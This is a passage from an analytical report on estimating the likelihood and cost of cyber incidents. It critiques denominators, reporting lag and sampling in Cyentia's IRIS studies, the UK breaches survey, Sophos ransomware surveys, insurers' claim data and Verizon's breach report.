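An appendix to the same study ranks the sectors differently. Education, which the main chart omits, comes first, at 1.60 times the median organisation's likelihood of having an incident. Finance is at 1.44 times and manufacturing at only 1.03. Utilities rank low in both the chart and the appendix. Cyentia doesn't explain the difference, but the appendix may cover a longer period than the latest year, which would raise the ranking of sectors with many past incidents.

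The study also gives two versions of the trends by company size. In the key findings, Cyentia reports that the probability more than doubled for firms with revenue under $1 billion and fell by 50% for those above $100 billion. In the main text, the doubling applies to firms under $100 million, and the probability for the largest firms fell by a third. The direction is the same in both versions, but an analyst who needs the size of the change has no way to choose between them.

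The gap between large and small firms depends even more on how Cyentia calculates it. When Cyentia compares incidents with the number of firms in each revenue group, firms above $100 billion score 620 and those under $10 million score 0.53, a ratio of nearly 1,200. In the modelled probabilities, the two groups are at 3.46 and 0.60 times the median, a ratio of less than six. The 620 makes sense only as the group's share of incidents divided by its share of firms. Cyentia describes it as a ratio of incidents to firms, but twenty such firms would then have had 12,400 incidents in a year, more than the whole database contains.

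Some of the excess among large firms comes from the way the database assigns incidents. Advisen's product description, *Cyber Loss Data*, states that the database links every incident to an ultimate parent company. A breach at a small subsidiary therefore counts against the whole group. Cyentia suspects this is why holding companies have such a high incident rate.

### The missing denominator

The sixfold and the 1,200-fold differences come from different denominators. The database lists organisations that had an incident, and nobody has a worldwide count of those that had none. Cyentia calculates its probabilities by dividing by the number of organisations in the database, and calls the result an upper bound. It accepts that this leaves out some very secure or lucky firms, but argues that most firms that will have an incident in future have probably had one before.

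To illustrate, suppose there are 100,000 firms, of which 10,000 are in the database. In one year, 930 of those 10,000 have a publicly known incident, or 9.3%. The other 90,000 have none, because any firm with a known incident enters the database. If 10,000 of those 90,000 firms face the same kinds of threat and belong in the denominator, the probability falls to 4.65%. If 40,000 do, it is 1.9%, and if all 90,000 do, it is 0.93%.

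Dividing by past victims also sets a minimum for the result. Every organisation in the 2022 edition's data had at least one incident in ten years, and 78% had exactly one. A firm with a single incident has a 10% chance of having had it in a randomly chosen year of the ten, however safe the firm is. The edition's upper bound was not far above that minimum, at 12.9% overall and 11.5% for the smallest firms it modelled. IRIS 2025 covers 17 years, so the equivalent minimum for the average year would be about 5.9% if every organisation in the denominator had an incident during the period. That is close to the middle of the published range of 2.5% to 9.3%. The rise over time still reflects when incidents happened, but the level depends heavily on the choice of denominator.

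The Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study Ransomware*, a special edition on attacks from 2019 to 2023, gives an upper bound of about 10% a year for ransomware alone, which is more than the 9.3% for all incidents in IRIS 2025. For firms with revenue of $10 million to $100 million, its upper bound for ransomware is 11.3%, close to the 11.5% for all incidents in IRIS 2022, although ransomware made up only 6.5% of incidents in the earlier data. One type of incident can't be more likely than all types together in the same population and period. Ransomware did become more common, but the similar results are probably due more to a method that starts from firms known to have been victims.

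Both older studies also published a lower bound, which IRIS 2025 dropped. For this, Cyentia divided by all registered American organisations and assumed that incidents were as frequent elsewhere. The 2022 edition gives these annual probabilities of at least one incident:

| Annual revenue | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million to $100 million | 0.46% | 11.53% |
| $100 million to $1 billion | 2.18% | 12.95% |
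| $1 billion to $10 billion | 6.56% | 17.04% |
| $10 billion to $100 billion | 14.20% | 21.93% |
| More than $100 billion | 29.30% | 29.33% |

Dividing the lower bound by the upper gives a rough estimate of the share of registered firms in the database. That share is about 4% for the smallest firms, 38% for firms with revenue of $1 billion to $10 billion, and nearly 100% for the largest. The choice of denominator therefore hardly matters for the largest firms, but it changes the estimate for the smallest by a factor of 25. Across all sizes, the published parameters of the lower-bound model give about 0.8%, compared with 12.9% for the upper bound. If the same ratio applied in 2024, the 9.3% estimate would fall to about 0.6%.

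Cyentia considered the lower bound too low because its calculation assumes that every registered firm is equally exposed, including those that barely use computers. In 2022 it also warned that the upper bound was probably too high, and placed the true value between the two. By 2025 it preferred to use only the upper bound, as the more cautious choice for risk management.

A cautious estimate of likelihood can lead to a bad budget decision. Suppose a defence costs $20,000 a year and halves a firm's chance of an incident that would cost $600,000. If the annual chance without the defence is 9.3%, it saves an average of $27,900 a year and is worth buying, but if the chance is 0.93%, it saves only $2,790 a year, less than its price.

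The true probability may also lie outside the two bounds, because both count only public incidents. Cyentia is confident that its data represent significant incidents well, which would mean they miss a smaller share of severe events. One partial outside check comes from Meurs and colleagues, who estimated 0.6% for Dutch companies with 51 to 250 employees, close to the ransomware edition's lower bound of about 0.5% overall. But their estimate included attacks missing from every list, so the agreement could be a coincidence.

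Differences between editions don't show how risk has changed. Claims Journal reported that the first edition, from 2020, compared about 56,000 incidents with the number of American firms. That edition gave a yearly probability of 2% for firms with revenue under $1 billion and just over 75% for those above $100 billion. Two years later, the figure for firms above $100 billion was 29%. The denominator can't explain this fall, since both bounds are the same for the largest firms, and the two editions cover largely the same decade. Most of the fall must come from a change in the model or in how the data were handled.

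### How late reports distort the latest figures

Several datasets show how long incidents take to reach the public record. *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond* (2019) examined a public breach database that recorded when each entry was submitted. Breaches submitted before 2010 were, on average, about 550 days old when they were added. Larger breaches did not take noticeably longer to arrive, whereas they did in the state records that UNSW BusinessThink described, so a correction for this delay that suits one database may fail in another.

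Delays also change over time. Sangari and Dallal separated the incidents in their merged data that surfaced fairly quickly from those that took much longer. The average delay in the quicker group was under 60 days until early 2016 and had risen to around 140 days by early 2018. *On the evolution of data breach reporting patterns and frequency* likewise found that the average delay in US state records lengthened after 2017. An analyst who corrected recent counts using the older, shorter delays would add too few incidents and could mistake slower reporting for a fall in attacks.

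Researchers can estimate the missing incidents by arranging the known ones in a table, with a row for each month of occurrence and a column for each month of reporting delay. Old rows are nearly complete, but recent ones have gaps where reports have yet to arrive. *Bayesian Nowcasting Data Breach IBNR Incidents* (2024) fills those gaps with a statistical model, using breaches collected by the Identity Theft Resource Center, an American non-profit. "IBNR" is an insurance term for "incurred but not reported".

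Zywave's data may have produced a false trend of this kind. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (Malavasi, Peters and colleagues, 2021) used a version that ended in July 2020, when the vendor was still called Advisen. In that version, the number of events rose until 2014 and then declined. In the later version used by IRIS 2025, the count levels off from 2013 and climbs again from about 2019. The two teams processed the data differently, but late entries probably explain part of the disagreement.

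Lag changes the mix of recorded incidents as well as the total. Ransomware victims usually notice at once, because their systems stop working or a demand arrives, but a quiet data theft can take years to discover. In the ransomware edition, ransomware made up 52% of recorded incidents in 2023, and Cyentia expected that share to shrink as reports of other incidents came in.

### The comparison with news coverage

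In IRIS 2025, the number of incidents appears to fall in the last quarter of 2024. To check whether the fall was real, Cyentia used data from Feedly, a company whose software scans news sites and other web sources. Feedly's AI model picked out reports of cyberattacks from 2024 and grouped articles about the same topic, so that heavy coverage of one attack would not look like many attacks. Cyentia then trained a classifier to keep only successful incidents at organisations.

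Feedly's data contained more than 3,500 incidents for the quarter, enough to fill the gap. Healthcare and finance had the most incidents in both sources, which suggests that the two sources cover similar victims. Cyentia concluded that the fall came from reporting lag, which is very likely right, given how regularly public databases show such falls. But the comparison can't measure the lag, because Cyentia does not compare the two sources' totals for an older quarter with nearly complete records. If Feedly normally finds more incidents than Zywave, some of the 3,500 would never have entered Zywave's data.

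Feedly's data were far less useful for estimating losses:

| Source and period | Median loss | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Historical data, 2014–2023 | $603,000 | $31.6 million |
| Historical data, 2024 | $950,000 | $40.6 million |
| Feedly, 2024 | $28.5 million | $786.9 million |

The likely cause is selection. Zywave serves insurers, who want records of small losses as well as large ones, while journalists concentrate on major breaches and disruptions. Suppose 90 incidents cost $500,000 each and ten cost $30 million each, so the median is $500,000. If journalists report the cost of two of the small incidents and eight of the large ones, the median reported cost is $30 million, even though every report is accurate. Feedly had more incidents with known losses in 2024 than the historical data did, so the larger sample was again more misleading.

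The same source can therefore be useful for checking whether incidents have become rarer but bad for estimating their cost. It can also be misleading about how attackers get in. Attacks through compromised software suppliers ranked third among intrusion methods in the Feedly data but last in the historical data. Cyentia suspects that reporters look harder for this detail than companies do when writing official disclosures.

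Cyentia's account of the loss comparison contains a mistake. Cyentia describes Feedly's median of $28.5 million as 30 times the historical median of $603,000, but it is 47 times that figure and 30 times the 2024 median of $950,000. The stated gap of almost $750 million at the 95th percentile also fits the 2024 figures, so Cyentia probably used 2024 data for both comparisons and quoted the wrong median. The $603,000 also appears as the median for 2015–2024 in one chart and for 2014–2023 in another. The periods share nine years, so the medians could be equal by chance, but a wrong label is at least as likely.

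### Two figures for the typical loss

The study's most prominent claim about cost is that the inflation-adjusted median loss rose fifteenfold, from $190,000 in 2008 to $2.9 million in 2024. But its comparison with Feedly gives a 2024 median of $950,000, about a third as much, apparently from the same historical data.

The two figures may differ because the $2.9 million is the end of a fitted trend and the $950,000 is the median of the losses recorded so far. The Cyentia Institute does model losses, using log-normal distributions with random effects. A log-normal distribution has many small values and a long tail of very large ones. A trend line can end well above the last year's observations if losses rose steeply in the years before. IRIS 2025 doesn't report whether this happened, and publishes too little about the trend for a reader to check.

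The study's results by incident type make the higher figure hard to believe as an overall median. Its trends put the 2024 median loss at $3.2 million for ransomware, $1.3 million for system intrusions, and only $6,900 for accidental disclosures and insider misuse. The overall median could be so close to the ransomware figure only if ransomware accounted for nearly all the recorded losses. If losses follow log-normal distributions that match the published percentiles, ransomware would have to account for about nine in ten of the losses from ransomware and intrusions combined, and even more once the much smaller losses from accidental disclosures are included. The remaining types could raise the median if they were very costly, but they made up less than 7% of incidents from 2019 to 2023.

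Losses have probably risen, but it is uncertain by how much. The 2022 edition found no statistically significant trend in median losses over two decades. Its median for 2012–2021 was $259,000, less than half the $603,000 that Cyentia later reported for a ten-year period. Part of the increase came from ransomware, whose typical loss rose from $1.3 million in 2022 to $3.7 million in 2023, according to the ransomware edition. The $950,000 figure is the safer one for a typical loss in 2024 because it describes recorded cases directly.

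The difference between the two medians also affects likelihood estimates when a question sets a minimum loss. Half of all losses exceed the median, so an organisation with a 9.3% chance of one incident has about a 4.7% chance of an incident that costs more than the median. That is the chance of losing more than $950,000 or more than $2.9 million, depending on which figure is right.

Either way, the calculation assumes that incidents with known losses resemble the rest, and few incidents have known losses. The 2022 edition had loss amounts for 1,893 of its 77,000 incidents. When Malavasi and colleagues kept only events with a known loss and full company details, 3,792 of 132,126 remained. Cyentia believes that records of major losses are more complete than those of minor ones. If so, most of the unknown losses are small, and the chance of exceeding either amount is lower than 4.7%.

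## Surveys of victims

In a survey, researchers define a population, choose organisations from it, and ask each one what incidents it had in the past year. They therefore know the denominator, whereas the IRIS 2025 study starts from organisations that had an incident, so Cyentia has to guess how many others to include. Victims can also tell researchers about incidents that never became public. But the results depend on who agrees to take part, what they noticed and how they understood the questions.

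### How the British survey works

The UK government publishes a survey of this kind every year. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and the Home Office commissioned the latest edition, the *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026). The research company Ipsos interviewed 2,112 businesses, 1,085 charities and 577 educational institutions between August and December 2025, mostly by telephone, and asked about the previous 12 months.

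Ipsos chose the businesses at random from a commercial directory, excluding sole traders, public bodies and businesses with no IT or online presence. It sampled larger firms more heavily because 81% of British employers have fewer than ten staff, so a proportional sample would have contained hardly any big companies. Firms with at least 250 employees make up 7% of the businesses interviewed but about 1% of the population.

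Weighting corrects this imbalance by making each large firm's answer count for less and each very small firm's for more. Ipsos used rim weighting, which adjusts the sample to match the population on one characteristic at a time (here size, industry and region) and repeats the cycle until all three match. Weighting also reduces precision. According to DSIT's technical report, the 2,112 interviews give about the same precision as 1,376 from an unweighted random sample. The 95% margin of error is 2.6 percentage points for a result near 50% and 1.6 points for one near 10%. For the 155 large firms alone, the margins are 8.5 and 5.1 points.

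These margins cover only random sampling error, not any differences between the firms that took part and those that didn't. Ipsos used 29,240 business records to get its 2,112 interviews, a response rate of 7%. After excluding unusable numbers and ineligible firms, the rate is 13%, compared with 27% in the last survey before the pandemic. As DSIT rightly points out, a low response rate makes bias possible but doesn't prove that there is any. DSIT also suspects that firms with serious incidents are less willing to take part, though it has no direct evidence of this.

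### Four definitions, four probabilities

The survey gives very different annual probabilities for different kinds of event:

| Event in the past 12 months | Share of businesses | Estimated number |
|---|---|---|
| Any breach or attack | 43% | 612,000 |
| Any cyber crime | 19% | 267,000 |
| Any cyber crime other than phishing | 3% | 38,000 |
| Ransomware with a ransom demand | 1% | 9,000 |

The 43% comes from reading respondents a list of events and asking whether any had happened, "even if they ended up having no impact on you". The list includes phishing, the use of fraudulent emails and websites to try to steal information or install malicious software. A business counts as attacked even if its staff received such an email and ignored it. Phishing was the only kind of attack for 51% of the affected businesses. Excluding those businesses reduces the 43% to about 21%.

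DSIT counts phishing as a cyber crime only if someone engaged with the message, for example by opening an attachment, or the attacker targeted that organisation specifically. It also tries to exclude attacks that software blocked and accidental breaches by staff. Phishing still accounts for most victims, and excluding it reduces the share of businesses that were victims from 19% to 3%. The 3% excludes fraud that followed a cyberattack, which DSIT counts separately and which also affected 3% of businesses. Some businesses may have suffered both, so adding the two figures could count them twice.

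The 1% for ransomware is rounded up from about 0.6%, based on DSIT's estimate of 9,000 businesses out of 1.42 million. With an effective sample of 1,376, the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.3% to 1.2%, a fourfold range. Because ransomware is rare, even a small share of mistaken answers can greatly distort the estimate. If 0.5% of businesses had received a ransom demand and another 0.5% wrongly thought they had, the survey's estimate would be twice the true rate. Ipsos now asks anyone who reports a ransom demand below £10 to confirm that the incident involved ransomware.

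Definitions also affect trends. The share of businesses whose devices were "targeted with ransomware" fell from 3% to 1% in a year, but the share that received a ransom demand was 1% in both years. An analyst who used only the first measure might conclude that ransomware had become much less common. The second measure shows no sign of a change, although a sample of this size is too small to detect a change of a few tenths of a percentage point.

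The ranking of industries also depends on whether it is based on all breaches and attacks or on cyber crime. Information and communication businesses were the most likely to report any breach or attack, at 63%, but their rate of cyber crime, 22%, was close to the average and below that of finance. Transport firms were slightly above average for breaches and attacks, at 45%, and joint lowest for cyber crime, at 12%. Some of these differences are due to chance, since only 81 information and communication businesses and 85 transport firms took part.

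Larger firms are more likely to report incidents. Among businesses with fewer than ten employees, 42% reported a breach or attack and 17% reported a cyber crime, compared with 69% and 48% of those with at least 250 employees. DSIT warns that small firms may notice fewer incidents because they have weaker monitoring, so the true gap could be narrower.

The survey also shows that some businesses are attacked repeatedly. DSIT estimates that British businesses suffered 5.19 million cyber crimes in a year, or about 3.7 per business. If those crimes had been spread at random, a business's chance of suffering at least one would have been 97%, using the formula for turning a rate into a probability. The survey found that 19% of businesses were victims, because each victim suffered 19 crimes on average. Half of the victims had three or fewer, while 5% had at least 100.

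### Why surveys are poor at measuring extreme losses

The median cost of a business's most disruptive breach or attack was £0, according to DSIT. A quarter of affected businesses lost £200 or more, and one in twenty lost £4,000 or more. These costs are low mainly because the typical event was a phishing email that did no harm. Among businesses that suffered an outcome, such as stolen money or lost access to files, the median was £560. For cyber crimes other than phishing, the median was £250.

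These are the respondents' own estimates, and many organisations don't track such costs. DSIT also warns that very costly incidents are "persistently difficult to measure robustly within a survey of this size". If one in 5,000 businesses (about 280 nationally) lost more than £1 million in a year, a simple random sample of 2,112 would have a 66% chance of including none of them. Each business in the sample represents about 670 nationally, so the estimate would be either zero or at least 670, more than twice the true number.

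Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley of Microsoft made a more general version of this argument in *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (2011). Losses from cybercrime are concentrated among a few victims, so even a representative sample of the population can give a poor estimate of losses. Nobody checks the answers either. They point out that in a survey of 1,000 people, one person who claims to have lost $50,000 adds $50 to the average loss, and so $10 billion to the estimate for a population of 200 million.

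Errors in reported losses do not cancel out, because someone who lost nothing can report a loss by mistake, but nobody can report a loss below zero. Suppose 1,000 firms answer a survey: 990 lost nothing, nine lost £10,000 each and one lost £100,000. The average loss is £190. If the last firm adds an extra zero to its answer, the average becomes £1,090, nearly six times as high. The median is £0 in both cases, so it is reliable but useless for estimating the total.

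The British survey is exposed to the same problem. Each interview with a business of fewer than ten employees represents about 1,000 such businesses, so one claim of a £1 million loss would add roughly £1 billion to a national total. Partly for this reason, DSIT advises against calculating such totals, and this year it stopped publishing average costs.

Researchers also checked the answers for suspicious values and listened to the interview recordings for five of them. They changed the data for two businesses. They couldn't confirm one firm's very high count of account takeovers, so they replaced it with "don't know". The other, a large business, had suffered an extremely expensive attack and given the highest answers the questionnaire allowed, so they raised its figures. A rule that deleted extreme answers would have removed this real attack from the data.

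### Where the high ransomware rates come from

Surveys by security vendors give far higher rates of ransomware. The best known are by Sophos, a British security company. Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2024* (2024) gives these results for the question "In the last year, has your organization been hit by ransomware?":

| Year of survey | Organisations asked | Hit by ransomware |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 5,000 | 51% |
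| 2021 | 5,400 | 37% |
| 2022 | 5,600 | 66% |
| 2023 | 3,000 | 66% |
| 2024 | 5,000 | 59% |

The latest edition, Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), doesn't give a base rate, because all 2,158 organisations it reports on were hit in the previous year. However, according to a note under one chart, 5,000 organisations answered the question about being hit. If the 2,158 victims all came from that group, the rate was 43%. By coincidence, this equals the British figure for any breach or attack, including phishing emails that were ignored.

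Firm size explains part of the gap between this 43% and the British 1%. Sophos surveys organisations with 100 to 5,000 employees, while most British businesses have fewer than ten. In the British survey, ransomware targeted devices at 1% of businesses overall, 3% of those with 50 to 249 employees and 7% of larger ones. The 7% is the closest match to Sophos' population, but half of Sophos' respondents in 2024 worked at organisations with more than 1,000 employees, and DSIT has no separate figure for that group. The 7% also comes from only 155 firms and has a margin of error of about four points, though even the upper end, around 11%, is about a quarter of 43%.

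Size matters much less in Sophos' data. In 2024, 47% of organisations with annual revenue under $10 million said they had been hit by ransomware, compared with 67% of those above $5 billion. The largest group's rate was 1.4 times that of the smallest, whereas in Britain large firms were about seven times as likely to report ransomware as businesses overall.

Differences in wording are unlikely to explain the whole gap between the Sophos and British figures. Sophos' phrase "hit by ransomware" can include an attack that failed, and 41% of the victims in its 2026 report stopped the attack before it encrypted any data. The British question is just as broad, since it asks about devices being "targeted" and tells respondents to include events with no impact. Counting only organisations whose data was encrypted reduces Sophos' rate to 41% in 2024 and 24% in 2026. Even on this stricter count, the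 2026 figure is more than three times the British one for large firms.

Respondents may nevertheless have understood Sophos' question very loosely. Sophos' *The State of Identity Security 2026* (2026) covers attacks that exploit logins and other credentials, and appears to use the same 5,000 interviews. It reports that 71% of organisations had at least one such "breach", but only 510 (10%) failed to stop their worst one before it did damage. About 250 of those 510 named ransomware as a consequence.

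Yet Sophos also reports that for 67% of ransomware victims, the ransomware incident and their worst identity attack were the same event. If that share applies to all 2,158 victims, this was the case for about 1,440 organisations. Most of them either counted an attack they had stopped as being "hit" or gave inconsistent answers.

Differences between countries don't explain the conflict either. Sophos' *The State of Ransomware in the UK 2026* (2026) is based on 120 British victims. For those 120 to be 7% of the British organisations questioned, Sophos would have had to question about 1,700 of them, a third of its sample from 17 countries.

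The surveys may also differ in who took part. Sophos' 2026 reports don't explain how Vanson Bourne, which ran the survey, found its respondents or how many people declined. If 7% of organisations had really been hit, victims would need to be ten times as likely as other organisations to take part for the survey to find 43%. The British survey may have the opposite bias. If victims were half as likely as others to speak to Ipsos, a true rate of 13% would appear as 7%, and victims would need to be only about five times as likely as others to take part in Sophos' survey. That is still a large difference, so the gap between the surveys probably reflects both who took part and how loosely they interpreted the question.

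Sophos' results have also changed implausibly fast. The share of respondents hit by ransomware rose from 37% in 2021 to 66% in 2022, far more than random error could explain, which is less than two points in samples of that size. Looser counting of failed attacks can't explain the rise either, because the share of all respondents whose data was encrypted also rose, from 20% to 43%. Either the number of victims roughly doubled in a year or the two samples differed in ways that Sophos doesn't describe.

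Commercial motives are another reason for caution. Vanson Bourne's *State of Ransomware 2025* (2025) describes the series as "helping drive significant engagement and coverage for the brand". A company that sells ransomware protection has little reason to look for a method that would give a lower rate, although this doesn't make the numbers false.

Other estimates are closer to the British survey's 7% than to Sophos' 43% or 59%. Meurs and colleagues estimated a yearly ransomware risk of 1.3% for Dutch companies with more than 250 employees, although their data ended in 2022 and their model could have missed attacks. Cyentia's upper bound for ransomware was about 10%, even though it started from past victims. An analyst who needs a rate for a British company with several hundred employees should start from the 7%, with its wide margin, and treat Sophos' figures as answers to a different, poorly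 defined question.

Daniel Woods and Lukas Walter reviewed estimates from many studies in *Reviewing Estimates of Cybercrime Victimisation and Cyber Risk Likelihood* (2022). The estimates vary widely, and they are hard to compare directly because the studies use different definitions and samples. Averaging them would not produce a better estimate, because the average would not describe any particular event or population.

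### Studies of organisations that were breached

A study of victims only can still help describe what happens once an attack is under way. Sophos reports that attackers encrypted data in 56% of ransomware attacks and that 48% of the organisations with encrypted data paid. An analyst can multiply a base rate from elsewhere by these shares if both sources define an attack the same way. Multiplying DSIT's 0.6% by Sophos' 56% would be a mistake, because DSIT's figure already excludes attacks without a ransom demand.

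IBM's yearly *Cost of a Data Breach* report, researched by the Ponemon Institute, also can't be used to estimate how likely a breach is, because it covers only organisations that have had one. The 2025 edition covers 600 such organisations and puts the average cost of a breach at $4.44 million. Researchers interview people at each organisation about lost business and spending on activities such as investigation and notification. The report is therefore useful for comparing costs between industries or seeing which activities cost the most.

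Earlier editions gave a probability anyway, with the 2019 report putting the chance of a breach within two years at 29.6%. Every organisation in that study had recently suffered a breach, so the figure can't be used to estimate the risk for organisations in general.

IBM's $4.44 million is an average for organisations that had a substantial breach, not the expected cost of a typical incident. The participants are not a random sample, and the main average leaves out the very largest breaches, which IBM analyses separately. DSIT's median of £0 doesn't contradict IBM's figure, because it includes incidents as minor as an ignored email. Multiplying DSIT's 43% by IBM's $4.44 million would give an expected loss of $1.9 million a year for every British business, which is far too high for a firm with five employees.

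Averages and medians differ greatly even within one group of victims. In its introduction, Sophos calls $1.7 million the "typical" cost of recovering from ransomware, but that is the average. The median is $375,000, which Sophos reports is unchanged since 2025. However, $375,000 is the midpoint of one of the cost ranges in its results, $250,000 to $500,000, so respondents probably chose a range and Sophos used its midpoint. If so, the real median could have moved from $260,000 to $490,000 without changing the published one.

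### What surveys find that public records miss

Despite these problems, a good survey captures many incidents that appear in no public source. Only 40% of affected businesses reported their most disruptive breach to anyone outside the organisation, according to DSIT.

The difference can be large for ransomware. DSIT estimates that 9,000 British businesses received a ransom demand, which is more than the largest of the three worldwide leak-site totals for 2025 (8,835). The survey's margin of error is wide, at roughly 5,000 to 17,000 businesses, and some respondents may have mistaken another kind of attack for ransomware. But even 5,000 would be far more than the number of British victims listed on leak sites. Many of the victims missing from those sites were probably small firms facing small demands, which matter more to a police force counting victims than to an insurer worried about catastrophic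 losses.

Because a survey samples a known population, it is also useful for smaller firms, where the database estimates are weakest. For companies with revenue of $10 million to $100 million, Cyentia's 2022 upper bound was 25 times its lower bound. DSIT found that 4% of British businesses with 50 to 249 employees, a roughly similar group, had suffered a cyber crime other than phishing, with a margin of error of only about two or three percentage points. The definitions differ, since Cyentia includes accidents and counts only public incidents.

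## Insurance claims, investigators' cases and mandatory reports

Surveys depend on what respondents remember and are willing to disclose. Insurers, investigators and regulators learn about incidents by handling them, so they usually have better details of each case. They differ in what they know about organisations that had no incident. An insurer has a list of these organisations, an investigator doesn't, and a regulator can draw one up only if the law defines who must report.

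### Claims divided by policies

Claim frequency is the number of claims in a year divided by the number of policies in force. An insurer has both numbers in its own books, whereas the Cyentia Institute had to guess the denominator for public loss records.

Coalition (2026), an American insurer that specialises in cyber policies, bases its figures on more than 100,000 policyholders in five countries. Help Net Security's *Backup strategies are working, and ransomware gangs are responding with data theft* (2026) gives Coalition's claim frequency for 2025 as 1.54%. Business email compromise, in which a criminal gets into a work email account, had a frequency of 0.47%, fraudulent money transfers 0.42% and ransomware 0.32%. The rates by company size come from Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Claims Frequency Rises but Severity Falls as Businesses Improve Defensive Posture* (2026). Chubb's *2026 Cyber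 Claims Report* (2026) has similar rates for the American customers of a much larger general insurer:

| Insurer | Customers' annual revenue | Claims per 100 policies, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Coalition | Under $25 million | 1.21 |
| Coalition | Over $100 million | 5.72 |
| Chubb (US) | Under $100 million | 1.39 |
| Chubb (US) | $100 million to $1 billion | 5.22 |
| Chubb (US) | $1 billion or more | 9.95 |

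The two insurers' rates are fairly similar where their size groups overlap. The rate for the largest companies is less stable. At Chubb it rose from 9.4 in 2023 to 15.2 in 2024, then fell to about 10 in 2025.

An insurer's overall claim rate also depends on its mix of customers. Coalition's rate rose by 3% in 2025, or about 0.05 percentage points. Since its large customers claim nearly five times as often as its small ones, replacing 1% of its customers with large companies would have been enough to cause the whole rise.

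Coalition's ransomware rate of 0.32% is about half the British government survey's estimate for ransom demands, and at the bottom of that survey's margin of error. If ransomware makes up the same share of claims among Coalition's largest customers as it does overall (21%), those customers' yearly ransomware rate is about 1.2%, close to Meurs and colleagues' 1.3% for larger Dutch companies. The 43% implied by Sophos' latest survey is about 36 times the 1.2% estimated for Coalition's largest customers.

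### What a pooled study leaves out

A study that collects claims from several insurers can be large and still lack the denominator needed to calculate how often claims occur. The *Cyber Claims Study 2025 Report* (2025) by NetDiligence, an American company that sells cyber-risk services to insurers, analyses 10,402 claims for incidents from 2020 to 2024. NetDiligence invited 67 organisations to contribute to the latest round, and 16 did. The report doesn't state how many policies the claims came from, and the number of policies could be 200,000 or several million.

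Trends in NetDiligence's claim counts are hard to interpret because the counts depend on which insurers send data. The study has about 2,800 claims for incidents in 2021 and 1,560 for 2022. Much of the drop may be real, since Chubb's claim frequency for middle-sized and large American companies fell by more than half between those years. But NetDiligence's count would also have fallen if one big insurer had stopped contributing.

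Comparisons between groups have the same problem. Companies with revenue of at least $2 billion made only 2% of NetDiligence's claims because there are few of them, yet Chubb's largest American customers claim about seven times as often as its smallest. NetDiligence also didn't know the company's revenue for 3,275 claims, and it counted nearly all of these as claims from smaller companies.

NetDiligence calls its data a "convenience" sample and makes no claims about statistical significance. The claims are anonymous, so it can't check whether two insurers submitted the same incident, though it thinks duplicates are rare. About 11% of claims were still open, so their costs will probably rise.

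The study is more useful for estimating the severity of incidents that lead to claims. Losses reached $1 million in 4% of claims by companies with revenue under $2 billion and in 43% of claims by larger ones. Multiplying Coalition's 1.54% claim rate by the 4% gives a company about a 0.06% chance, or one in 1,600, of making a claim that large in a year. This is probably too high for Coalition's typical customer, because the smaller companies in NetDiligence's data have an average revenue of $108 million.

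### Who is insured, and for what

Even an exact claim frequency describes only insured companies, which may differ from uninsured ones. *SoK*, a review of cyber insurance research by Dambra, Bilge and Balzarotti, discusses two reasons why insured companies could have more incidents. Companies know more about their own weaknesses than insurers do, so risky companies may be keener to buy cover (adverse selection). Companies may also take less care once an insurer bears the loss (moral hazard).

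Insurers' own decisions have the opposite effect. They ask applicants about their security, can reject those with the weakest security, and often help customers improve theirs. Coalition, for example, alerts policyholders to weaknesses in their networks. The net error could be in either direction, and it can change when insurers tighten their standards.

Such a change may explain part of the fall in claims after 2020. Chubb's claim frequency for its largest American customers dropped from 26 per 100 policies in 2020 to 9 in 2022, which Chubb attributes to better security. In the same period, insurance became scarcer or more expensive, according to the *Report on the Cybersecurity Insurance Market* (2025) by the NAIC, the association of American state insurance regulators. Total premiums grew by 61% in 2021 while the number of policies fell by about 7%. Insurers in such a market can choose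 their customers more carefully and raise deductibles, the part of each loss that the customer pays.

A higher deductible can reduce claims without any change in attacks. Suppose 1,000 insured companies have 50 incidents in a year, of which 20 cost less than $10,000, 15 cost between $10,000 and $25,000, and 15 cost more. If companies claim only when a loss exceeds the deductible, a $10,000 deductible produces 30 claims, or 3 per 100 companies. A $25,000 deductible produces 15 claims, or 1.5 per 100. In NetDiligence's data, the amounts customers had to pay first ranged from nothing to $30 million, so its claims don't have a common severity threshold.

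Policies also determine which events appear in claims data. An excluded loss may never become a claim, and some covered losses involve no attack. One Chubb customer received thousands of legal demands alleging that a tracking tool on its website broke a Californian privacy law. The claims were settled for about $6.5 million. The *2026 InsurSec Report* (2026) from At-Bay, another specialist insurer, attributes 14% of claims to customers' vendors and clients, with no security failure in the insured company's own systems. At-Bay's claims for liability to third parties rose by 70% in 2025, ten times as fast as its overall claim frequency.

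Lawsuits may account for most of the gap between American and European claim rates. Chubb's largest customers in Europe and the UK made 1.75 claims per 100 policies in 2025, compared with 9.95 in the US. Chubb attributes the difference mainly to the lack of such lawsuits in Europe, although its European group also includes somewhat smaller companies. An analyst estimating the chance of an attack should therefore use the claim frequency for a particular cause, such as ransomware, instead of for all claims.

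### The Verizon report

Investigators' cases have no equivalent of an insurer's policy count. The largest collection is in Verizon's yearly report, which combines public incidents with data from almost a hundred contributors, including incident response firms, police forces, insurance brokers and reinsurers. Verizon codes all the incidents under one scheme and normally drops records that lack enough detail.

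The 2026 edition has a margin of error of 0.9 percentage points for breaches, but this covers only random error. Verizon describes its data as a convenience sample and warns that it may overrepresent ransomware, because so many ransomware cases are available.

Between the previous edition of Verizon's report and this one, ransomware rose from 44% to 48% of breaches, and the total number of breaches rose from more than 12,000 to more than 22,000. The number of ransomware breaches therefore doubled, from about 5,300 to 10,600, whereas leak-site trackers found increases of 30% to 46% in 2025. At least part of Verizon's increase came from better collection, because it had added contributors and begun collecting more bulk data on ransomware groups and large extortion campaigns.

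Changes in categories also affect the shares. The share of breaches that began with stolen or misused credentials fell from 22% to 13%, but a third of that fall occurred because Verizon had started to count pretexting, in which an attacker deceives someone with an invented story, as a separate way in. Without that change, the share would have been 16%.

In an appendix to the report, the risk analyst Tony Martin-Vegue warns readers not to treat the 48% as their own chance of being hit by ransomware. The figure is a share of recorded breaches, and that share can rise even while the risk falls.

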